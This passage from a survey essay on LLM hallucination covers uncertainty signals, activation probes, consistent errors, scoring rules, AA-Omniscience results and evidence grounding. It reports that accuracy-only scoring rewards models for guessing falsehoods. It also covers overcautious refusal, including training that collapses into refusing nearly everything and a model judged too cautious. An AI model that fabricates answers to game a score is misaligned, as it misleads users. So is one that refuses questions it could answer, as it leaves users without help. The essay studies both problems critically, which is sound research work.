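If we counted exact wordings instead, the last two rows would also score 2.30, and we would mistake differences in wording for uncertainty about the answer.

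A second language model groups the samples by checking whether two answers imply each other. A blog post of the same title by OATML (2024), the Oxford research group behind the method, describes two grouping errors. In one, the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames. In the other, it separated full dates from answers that gave only the year, and so reported uncertainty where there was none. The method needs roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

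OATML calls the errors it detects "confabulations", meaning errors that change when someone repeats the question. Kim and colleagues use the word in nearly the opposite sense.

### Stated confidence and calibration

It takes less compute to ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability it gives to the word "True". Researchers usually score such a signal by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this method on four open models in *Too Consistent to Detect*. On errors that varied from sample to sample, it scored between 0.67 and 0.85, while semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92.

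*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* gives a reason to expect pretraining to produce some such signal. It defines a model's confidence as the share of sampled answers that have the most common meaning, which is 50% in the Toronto example. Correcting a mismatch between this confidence and the model's accuracy would reduce the loss, as with distributional calibration, so the model should learn the correction during training if it is easy to learn. It is easy if the model can predict the meaning of its answer before writing the first word.

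This also explains why calibration can fail when a model reasons at length, since its final answer is hard to predict before the reasoning starts. Post-training also removes the guarantee, because it no longer optimizes text prediction. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the answers of Llama 2's chat version depended more on how the question was phrased than those of the pretrained version. Further training might repair some of the damage. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes rewarding correct answers for agreeing with the model's other attempts and incorrect ones for disagreeing with them.

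Good calibration isn't enough for a model to abstain on the right questions. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to decide which questions to skip.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Early probes mostly dealt with short answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), for instance, predicted semantic entropy from activations to avoid repeated sampling.

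Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, extended the method to long replies. They had five open models write detailed answers about famous people, court cases and many other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then used web search to label the names, dates and citations in each reply as supported or not, and the researchers trained probes to predict those labels word by word. The labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels, and in a test with planted errors, the labeling procedure caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

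The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. The linear probe leaves the model unchanged, while the adapted probe also adds a small set of trainable weights to it. Neither probe was trained on the medical or mathematical prompts.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual replies | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical replies | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
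| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Probes transferred less well from short answers to long replies than in the other direction. Those trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long replies than probes trained on long replies.

A probe on one model could also detect fabrications in text that a different model had written, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. This is useful in practice, but it complicates the interpretation because the reading model has no record of whether the writing model recalled a fact. Much of what the probe detects must therefore be the reading model's assessment of the text itself. Probes on larger models did better on text from every model, which fits this explanation.

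Obeso and colleagues then used the signal to stop Llama-3.3-70B as soon as any token's score passed a threshold, and replaced the answer with an abstention. Without this, the model attempted about 80% of the questions in SimpleQA and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised the accuracy of the answers it still gave, but reducing fabrication meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

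On long replies, the best probes caught about 70% of fabricated items while wrongly flagging 10% of genuine ones. If a signal that accurate screened 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, it would leave 54 right and 12 wrong, so 18% of the remaining answers would be wrong. Reducing that to below 1% with the same rate of false alarms would require catching more than 98% of the wrong answers.

### How much the activations add

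A probe can score well without detecting anything about the model's knowledge, because a question's wording can indicate how hard it is. Questions about obscure villages, for example, are harder than questions about Paris. Kazei therefore compared probes with classifiers that used only features of the question. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than these classifiers, which is within the noise.

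For Llama 3.2 3B, the gain was 21 to 25 points on two standard sets of trivia questions. About 81% of that probe's advantage over always guessing the more common outcome remained when Kazei applied it to a different set of questions. Llama may differ from Qwen3 and Gemma 2 because its developers included a training stage that taught it to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma 2 describe no similar stage.

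Comparing probes with a baseline that uses both the question and the model's output is a harder test. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that activations raised AUROC by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model on multiple-choice questions. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, the gain was under 0.005, but the output alone already gave a nearly perfect score.

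*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations early in a model's reasoning only weakly predicted which questions it would get right, once the researcher controlled for difficulty. They could still separate a correct from an incorrect answer to the same question. That would help a system choose between candidate answers, but it would help less in deciding which questions to skip, because that requires comparing different questions.

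### Familiar names and the default refusal

Probes show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues looked for a mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They replaced parts of the network with an approximation built from 30 million "features", units that often respond to a single recognizable concept. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened which others on a particular prompt.

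When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name. A group of "can't answer" features promoted this reply. Features that respond to almost any question from a user activate this group, so refusal seems to be the default. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replied "Basketball".

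The researchers tested this by intervening in the original model. When they strengthened the familiar-name features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they weakened the features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes expressed uncertainty. Post-training seems to matter, because without the chat format the same model continued a sentence about Batkin by saying he plays pickleball.

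The mechanism misfires when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. Some of the familiar-name features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer about him too. Recognizing a person is evidence that a model can answer questions about them, but only weak evidence that it knows any particular fact.

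The refusal features also respond to things other than missing knowledge. In a later note in its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic reports that asking a model to play a child strengthened an "I don't know" feature on a question the model normally answers correctly.

These are case studies of one model. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not produce a refusal, so the circuit they found is only part of the mechanism.

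Kazei's experiments suggest that part of what looks like a knowledge signal only controls how a reply begins. Pushing Qwen3-1.7B's activations in a "refusal" direction could make every fabricated answer start like a refusal, but only about a third became actual refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same words worked equally well. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into fabrications and left correct answers intact.

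### Recall and truth

The probes and interventions above contradict the general claim by IvY (2026), in an AI-assisted essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that recall and confabulation are "indistinguishable by any internal mechanism accessible during inference". IvY argues that training rewards plausible completions and never requires a model to detect gaps in its knowledge, but pretraining does penalize misplaced confidence. The essay's experiment doesn't test the recall of facts, because it consists of five questions about the model itself, such as what it learned from earlier conversations.

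Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, defend a narrower claim with much better evidence. They argue that activations show whether a model is using something it has learned about the subject, which isn't the same as whether its answer is true. The same learned association between Barack Obama and Chicago may lead a model to answer correctly that he worked there and wrongly that he was born there.

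They gave Llama-3-8B 12,293 factual prompts. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. The model produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

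Probes separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but reached only 0.58 to 0.69 on associated errors. The probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.86 on unassociated errors and was no better than chance on associated ones. After training to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of them, but it also refused about 30% of the questions it had answered correctly. When it was trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of the questions that had led to them.

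Associated errors resemble correct answers partly by definition, since errors are classed as associated when they depend on the subject's name as heavily as correct answers do. But the two groups also looked alike in measurements that weren't used to sort them, such as the strength of the model's representation of the name.

Even a perfect detector of unassociated errors would therefore leave many falsehoods. If Llama-3-8B had abstained on exactly those 7,381 prompts, 71% of its answers would have been correct, up from 29%. The rest would have been associated errors, which are more common for popular subjects. Among the most popular subjects, 52% of answers were correct and 14% were associated errors, so about one in five of the answers left after abstention would be wrong.

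### Errors that never vary

Agreement between samples cannot reveal an error when a model always gives the same wrong answer. If all ten samples give Toronto as the answer, their semantic entropy is zero. Sebastian Farquhar acknowledged this when the method came out, telling the University of Oxford (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

Tan and colleagues measured how common such errors are. They counted an error as consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all had the same wrong meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. Consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

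The table shows the range of AUROC over four models and two sets of questions.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the same model | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probes on the same model and a second one | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy is almost guaranteed, because the researchers selected these errors for having no variation. The decline in the probes' performance is more informative, because the researchers didn't use activations to select the errors. The probes still did much better than chance, so consistent errors do leave some trace in the activations. But when the researchers trained a probe on one set of questions and tested it on the other, its score on consistent errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79.

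Tan and colleagues do not establish the causes, but suggest that common misconceptions in the training data may be one. A model that learned a falsehood from many documents would have learned it the same way it learns truths, so it may have no internal signal that distinguishes the two. The theorem on detection from true examples likewise implies that a detector needs information about what is false.

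A second model can often help detect a model's consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. This explains the last row of the table, where a probe on a second model is used to check the first model's answer. This method would still miss errors that both models learned from the same source.

### Correct answers that models do not give

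A model can also fail to give an answer that it can recognize as correct. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models roughly 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and measured how often a probe ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. They compared this with the best ranking based on the model's output probabilities. The probe did 40% better on average, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

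For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer by hand. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. Like GPT-4o with its lists of authors, these models could recognize answers that they couldn't retrieve. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers improved accuracy by a relative 12%, but the probe can't choose an answer that never appears in the sample.

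Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined the moment when a model starts its answer. In a substantial fraction of failures, they could decode the first token of the correct answer from the middle of the network, but the model output a different token. Raising the support for the correct token to the level typical of successful answers fixed the first token in most failures, for most of the models, but most of the full answers were still wrong. A model can begin a name correctly and then complete it with someone else's surname, so a decodable first token does not establish that the model knows the fact.

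In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported that a simple measure computed from fifty labeled examples detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for output probabilities. The measure didn't transfer from ordinary factual questions to questions about common misconceptions. They concluded that models hold more information about correctness than their outputs use, but the paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so they may have revised that conclusion.

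### When an external check can replace the signal

A truthful system doesn't strictly need a signal inside the model. Suppose a program checks every birthday a model proposes against a complete and accurate register, and abstains if the dates differ. The system would make no errors about birthdays even if the model's activations were identical for right and wrong dates. The model would only have to propose the right date often enough for the system to be useful.

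Outside information can replace much of the internal signal, even when it is far cruder than a register. In Cheang and colleagues' tests, the number of views of a subject's Wikipedia page separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, not far below the probes. When Tan and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to check a 7-billion-parameter one for consistent errors, the best combination gave no weight to the smaller model's own probe.

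A system that has only a question and a model needs an internal signal to decide when to answer, or at least a rule about the questions themselves, such as refusing those about recent events. Its error rate depends on how well that signal or rule separates right answers from wrong ones. Current signals do worst on errors the model makes consistently. More generally, every useful system that would otherwise get some questions wrong needs some quantity, internal or external, that separates its right answers from its wrong ones and controls whether it answers.

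## Scoring that does not reward guessing

A model that can abstain, and has a fairly good signal of when to, may still guess because developers train models, and choose between versions of them, partly by counting right answers. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both add nothing to that count, so guessing never lowers the score.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best policy under such scoring. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and at least one plausible answer must have a probability above zero, so giving that answer beats abstaining. This holds whatever the model believes, accurately or not. If we ask for the birthdays of 1,000 strangers, a model that guesses will average about 2.7 points and state about 997 falsehoods, while a model that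 abstains will score zero and state none.

### How large the penalty must be

Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when p + Lp > L, so the model should answer only if p is greater than

t = L/(1 + L)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L = 3 points, and abstaining earns 0, the confidence threshold t for answering is 75%. A model that is 60% sure of its answer would average 0.6 points under plain accuracy, which has no penalty. With the penalty, it would average 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain.

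| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average score for a guess that is 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Giving points for abstention has the same effect as penalizing errors. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, a guess that earns 0.6 points on average scores less than abstaining.

If a model's confidence is accurate and it follows this rule, each answer it gives has more than a t chance of being right, so on average less than a fraction 1 − t of its answers are wrong. Guaranteeing an error rate below 1% this way requires a penalty of 99 points. A smaller penalty may be enough in practice, because a model is usually much more confident in its easy answers than the threshold requires.

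The right penalty for a wrong answer, L, depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but any L above zero fits that ranking, including one so small that a model should guess when it is 5% sure.

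### What popular tests reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests used in four influential leaderboards and found that nine of the tests give essentially no credit for "I don't know". These nine include multiple-choice exams without that option, mathematics problems with a single correct answer, and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and a wrong repair scores the same as an admission of failure.

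The tenth, WildBench, has language models grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a made-up answer.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, measures both accuracy and calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration doesn't measure fabrication, because a model that gave a false answer to every question with 0% stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

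Some tests penalize errors or record abstentions separately. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more such tests will help much while developers compete on tests that do neither. They argue from what developers optimize and do not measure how leaderboards changed any particular model.

### Two models on the same questions

SimpleQA shows how a scoring rule can favor the less truthful of two models. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the test, grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and describes the ideal model as one that skips questions when it isn't confident. But developers often report only the percentage of questions answered correctly, which treats a skipped question the same as a wrong answer.

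Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on all 4,326 questions, first with the question alone and then with an added instruction to make a best guess. These are new runs, so the percentages differ somewhat from the OpenAI figures given earlier.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
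| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Given only the question, o4-mini scores 4.6 points higher on accuracy but gives more than three times as many false answers. Deducting even a tenth of a point per error would reverse the ranking.

The second pair of rows shows that GPT-5-mini could answer at least as many questions correctly as o4-mini. When it was told to guess, the share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points and the share it got right rose by about 6, so only about one in eleven of the added guesses was right. It had mostly been right to abstain. But when it was given the question alone, more than half of its answers were wrong, so with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer it would have scored below a model that always abstained.

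### Stating the rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring rule in the question itself. A test-taker who knows that a wrong answer loses 3 points can decide when to guess, as students do in exams that deduct marks. If the rule is hidden, a model has to infer how much an error matters.

They tested the effect on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, again with the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. (The notes that accompany the code, *Reproducing the experiments*, list the OpenAI model as GPT-5.2.) They wanted to know whether a developer who looked only at the scores would adopt a simple method for reducing fabrication. In this method, a model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. The system gives the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't.

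Each cell below gives the average score per question without the method and then with it.

| Model | Hidden rule, L = 0 | Hidden rule, L = 1 | Stated rule, L = 0 | Stated rule, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
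| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the method lowers for every model, so a developer who selects on accuracy would reject it. The improvement shows in the share of wrong answers, which is the difference between the first two columns. For GPT-5, that share fell from about 44% to 14%, while accuracy fell by 7 points. For Grok 4, it fell from 47% to 15%, while accuracy fell by 13 points.

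A penalty of 1 is enough to reverse that decision, even when the rule is hidden. When the rule is stated, the models also adjust to it. Without the method, Grok 4's score at L = 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 once the question included the penalty. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions by default, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was instructed to guess. Scoring by accuracy alone had penalized its abstentions and understated what it knew.

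When the scoring rule is stated and L = 0, abstaining has no benefit, so Kalai and colleagues changed the method to have the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The small gains in this setting come only from having a second attempt.

Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the penalty was stated in the question. Each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. With one exception, they abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Telling a model the threshold helps only as far as its confidence is accurate, and these models were overconfident.

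As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely tell a chatbot how much harm a wrong answer would do. A model could learn to abstain when a question states a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't. GPT-5 abstained on only about 7% of the questions when given no rule, the condition most like ordinary use. Tests with stated rules show whether a model can control its guessing, but tests with hidden penalties are still needed to show whether it does so unprompted.

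### AA-Omniscience and current models

The most widely reported test that penalizes errors is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system writes the questions from authoritative sources and filters out ambiguous or easy ones. Models answer without search or other tools. They are told in the prompt to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong, but they aren't told how much better.

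A second model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues then calculate an index:

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

This sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, so an answer is worth giving if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The separate hallucination rate is a share of only the questions a model did not answer fully correctly. When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero on the index. GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus led the index with 36% accuracy because it gave fewer wrong answers.

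Even the most accurate model can answer wrongly on most of the questions it doesn't know. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model*, published by Artificial Analysis in April 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy so far, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. Out of 100 questions, it would get 57 right. Of the other 43, it would answer about 37 wrongly and abstain or be partly right on about 6.

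The table gives approximate counts per 100 questions for four models on the original version, calculated from the accuracy, hallucination rates and index scores that Artificial Analysis published.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22 | 22 | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 64% | 43 |
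| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 43 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got only about two fewer questions right than GPT-5.5 but gave about 15 fewer wrong answers. In its September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that the new model answered more questions than Fable 5, which raised both its accuracy and its hallucination rate, and that the two effects canceled out. With a penalty of 1, two extra right answers offset two extra wrong ones. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5 would have scored about −1 and Fable 5.1 about −4, and a model that always abstained would have beaten both.

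In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to a 3,000-question version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% accuracy and a net score (the new name for the index) of 67. The difference implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, or between half and two-thirds of those it doesn't get right.

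Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on that board, at 4%. Models with low rates leave more questions without a full answer, though the board allows only a rough estimate of how many. Versions of Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores, the third of which is 64. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score is therefore at most 64, and with a hallucination rate of 4%, it can get at most about two-thirds of the questions right. It leaves about a third or more without a full answer and answers fewer than 4% of all questions wrongly.

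The hallucination rate is misleading by itself because a model can lower it by answering almost nothing. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%. A very small model also ranks third on the current leaderboard, at 8%.

Combining this rate with accuracy can even penalize right answers. Artificial Analysis's main index of model ability, described in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and the share of non-hallucinations (1 minus the hallucination rate) 5%. A model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions would earn 7.9 + 5 × 9/21 = 10.04 points. If it answered one more question correctly instead of abstaining, it would earn 8.0 + 5 × 8/20 = 10.00. Its score would fall because the same 12 wrong answers would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right.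 The net score avoids this problem because a right answer always raises it by the same amount.

### Training a model to abstain

The same scoring rule can serve as a reward in post-training, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. In principle, the best policy is then to answer when the chance of being right exceeds t and abstain otherwise, but training may not reach that policy.

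Suppose a model can answer 40% of its training questions correctly, and it gains 1 point for each right answer and loses 3 for each wrong one. It averages 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = −1.4 points per question if it answers everything, 0 if it abstains on everything, and 0.4 if it answers only the questions it gets right. Switching from answering everything to abstaining on everything therefore gains 1.4 points per question, without the model having to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Learning to make that distinction gains only another 0.4. A model that stops answering also gets no more feedback on its answers, so training could stall with the model refusing nearly everything. Developers can reduce this risk by starting with a small penalty or by making sure the model keeps attempting some questions during training.

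The refusal training by Cheang and colleagues, described earlier, gives an idea of how many right answers a model might lose by guessing less, though it used examples of refusal instead of a numerical reward. If its refusal rates (82% for unassociated errors and about 30% for correct answers) held across all of their prompts, the training would remove about 6,050 falsehoods and about 1,050 right answers. This would raise the model's total score if the penalty for a falsehood were more than about 0.17 times the credit for a right answer. If only right answers counted, the score would fall by about 30%.

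A refusal is excessive if the withheld answer's chance of being right was above t, the threshold set by the error penalty L. We can estimate that chance by telling the model to guess on the questions it would otherwise decline and scoring its answers. On SimpleQA, about 9% of these answers were right for GPT-5-mini and roughly 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, neither model was too cautious for a user who gives errors and right answers equal weight, but Claude Opus 4.5 was too cautious for a user who wants a lead to check and loses little if it is wrong. An average can also hide individual questions that the model could have answered with confidence.

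Differences between commercial models show that low error rates are achievable, but they don't isolate the effect of the reward, because each new model also differs in size, data and other ways. Kalai and colleagues don't isolate it either, because they prompted existing models rather than training new ones. A direct test would train copies of one model with several values of L and compare their error rates and how many correct answers they lose.

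### What incentives cannot supply

One objection is that a model fabricates because it lacks the facts, and no scoring rule can supply them. Results on AA-Omniscience give this some support. GPT-5 answered about 49% of the questions wrongly in November 2025, and Fable 5.1 about 24% in September 2026. Over the same period the best accuracy rose from 39% to 67%, while the two models' hallucination rates differed only modestly, at 81% and 73%. If Fable 5.1 had guessed as freely as GPT-5, it would still have answered only about 27% of the questions wrongly, so nearly all of the improvement came from knowing more. Artificial Analysis (2026) likewise attributes Fable 5's record score in June mainly to higher accuracy.

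However much models learn, they will still be unable to answer some questions, such as what a stranger's birthday is. Guessing is still the best response to these questions when only accuracy is scored, but a penalty for wrong answers makes "I don't know" the better response.

A more serious version of the objection is that a penalty cannot separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones if the model's confidence does not. The model in the earlier example is right 60% of the time and 60% confident in every answer. With a penalty of 1, it should answer everything, and 40% of its answers will be wrong. With a penalty of 3, it should abstain on everything, which makes it useless. No value of the penalty L makes it answer only the questions it knows. Even a penalty of 99 will not stop a model from naming Toronto as the capital of Canada if it is certain of that, and a consistent error like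 this also passes the two-answer check described above.

Better scoring therefore determines whether the model uses the signal it has, but it can't replace knowledge or an accurate signal. GPT-5's two answers to each question contained enough information to remove about two-thirds of its errors, but using that information lowered its score under ordinary accuracy.

### When guessing must not pay

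A system can abstain appropriately even when some of the tests its developers use reward guessing. The theorem about guessing applies to the best policy, which real training only approximates. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions, although most popular tests give no credit for abstaining. An outside program can also block a model's guesses, whatever reward the model was trained on.

Developers cannot fully optimize a useful system for a score that rewards guessing and still get one that abstains when it should. This applies to choosing which version to release as well as to training. If a developer trains one version with a penalty for errors and another without, and releases whichever has the higher accuracy, the penalty has no effect on what users get. An outside program that blocks guesses has the same problem, because it lowers accuracy and developers must still decide to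 keep it.

A system that can't answer every question correctly must be trained and selected under scoring that doesn't make guessing the best policy when its chance of being right is below the level its use requires. If that level is t, the penalty for an error must be at least t/(1 − t) times the reward for a right answer. For example, if an answer has to be 90% likely to be right, the penalty must be at least nine times the reward.

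## Evidence for each claim: grounding and retrieval

A penalty for errors makes a system abstain when its answer is too likely to be wrong, but it doesn't require the system to have evidence for the answers it gives. *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* (Bouyamourn, 2023) proposes that requirement. A system has evidential closure if everything it asserts means the same as some claim for which it has evidence. The evidence can be a sentence in a trusted text or information from a sensor such as a camera. If a system's only evidence is the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia", it may write that Australia's capital is Canberra, but not that Canberra has a lake, even though that is true.

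### Why text alone leaves truth open

Bouyamourn holds the training text and the prompt fixed and considers two possible worlds, one in which a certain sentence is true and one in which it is false. A language model's probabilities depend only on the text and the prompt, so the model writes the same sentence in both worlds, and in one of them it is wrong. In his example, Joe Biden won the 2020 US presidential election, but for some prompt and training text the most likely continuation may be that Donald Trump did. In statistical terms, the data do not identify which sentences are true.

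A training text that contains only true statements doesn't solve this, because several possible worlds can still fit it, as in the number game.

The proof shows that a false statement is always possible, but Bouyamourn is clear that it doesn't show that models always hallucinate, and it gives no error rate. It also relies on a case where the facts change but the training text stays the same, which rarely happens in practice. If Trump had won in 2020, newspapers and encyclopedias would have reported it, and a model trained on them would have given a different answer. The proof also treats each sentence as an indivisible unit whose truth doesn't depend on the others. It therefore applies to sums as much as to elections, though a model that has learned to add doesn't need separate evidence for each new sum.

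Bouyamourn says a truthful system must learn three things:

- what the world is like (perceptual learning)
- which sentences describe which states of the world (extensional learning)
- which sentences mean the same as each other (intensional learning)

A system with a camera pointed at a bridge has to detect that a truck is crossing, connect this with the sentence "A truck is crossing the bridge", and recognize that "There is a truck going over the bridge" means the same. A system that works from an encyclopedia only has to learn which sentences mean the same, because the encyclopedia's writers have already observed the world and described it. Bouyamourn proves that if a system perceives perfectly and has learned the other two skills well enough, everything it asserts is true. If its perception is flawed, its statements still match what it perceived, but they may be false.

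### Too strict about inference, too lenient about evidence

Taken literally, evidential closure would forbid most useful writing, because it allows only statements synonymous with the evidence. If the evidence is "The restaurant is Italian and cheap", a system couldn't state "The restaurant is Italian", which contains less information but must be true if the evidence is. Every summary omits information in this way. If a timetable lists a train's departure as 9:00 and its journey time as two hours, the system also couldn't state that the train arrives at 11:00.

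Elsewhere in the paper, Bouyamourn describes a faithful model as one whose evidence entails its sentences, meaning that the sentences can't be false if the evidence is true. That version allows both the summary and the arrival time, but it still excludes well-founded predictions. For example, a drug helping 95% of patients in a trial doesn't entail that it will help the next patient. But a system can report the 95% and call the benefit likely without fabricating anything.

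The definition of synonymy also causes trouble in mathematics. Bouyamourn counts two sentences as synonymous if they are true in exactly the same circumstances. "Eight plus three is eleven" is true in all circumstances, and so is every mathematical theorem. On the ordinary understanding of "circumstances", evidence for the sum would therefore permit a system to assert any theorem. The paper's formal model avoids this by allowing each fact to be true or false independently, but then each new sum again needs its own evidence. A workable condition would require the system to be able to derive the claim from its evidence.

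A system needs explicit evidence to keep its error rate low only when it must answer questions whose answers it can't reliably recall or work out. Models name capital cities correctly from memory because their training text repeated them often. A system that answered only questions like these could stay below a 1% error rate without consulting any source.

Evidential closure also does not guarantee truth, because evidence can be false. If an encyclopedia gives the wrong year for a battle, a system that repeats the year still satisfies the condition. Bouyamourn calls such a system faithful but not factual. He adds that reasonable people disagree about what counts as evidence in some fields, and that treating one data set as the truth is risky. He also expects the cost of collecting evidence to limit these systems more than model size does, since they can assert only what they can verify.

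### Six conditions for a supported answer

Developers mostly supply evidence through retrieval. The system searches a document collection or the web and gives the model the most relevant passages along with the question. The model then answers from those passages, often with citations. Six conditions must hold for the answer to be correct and properly supported.

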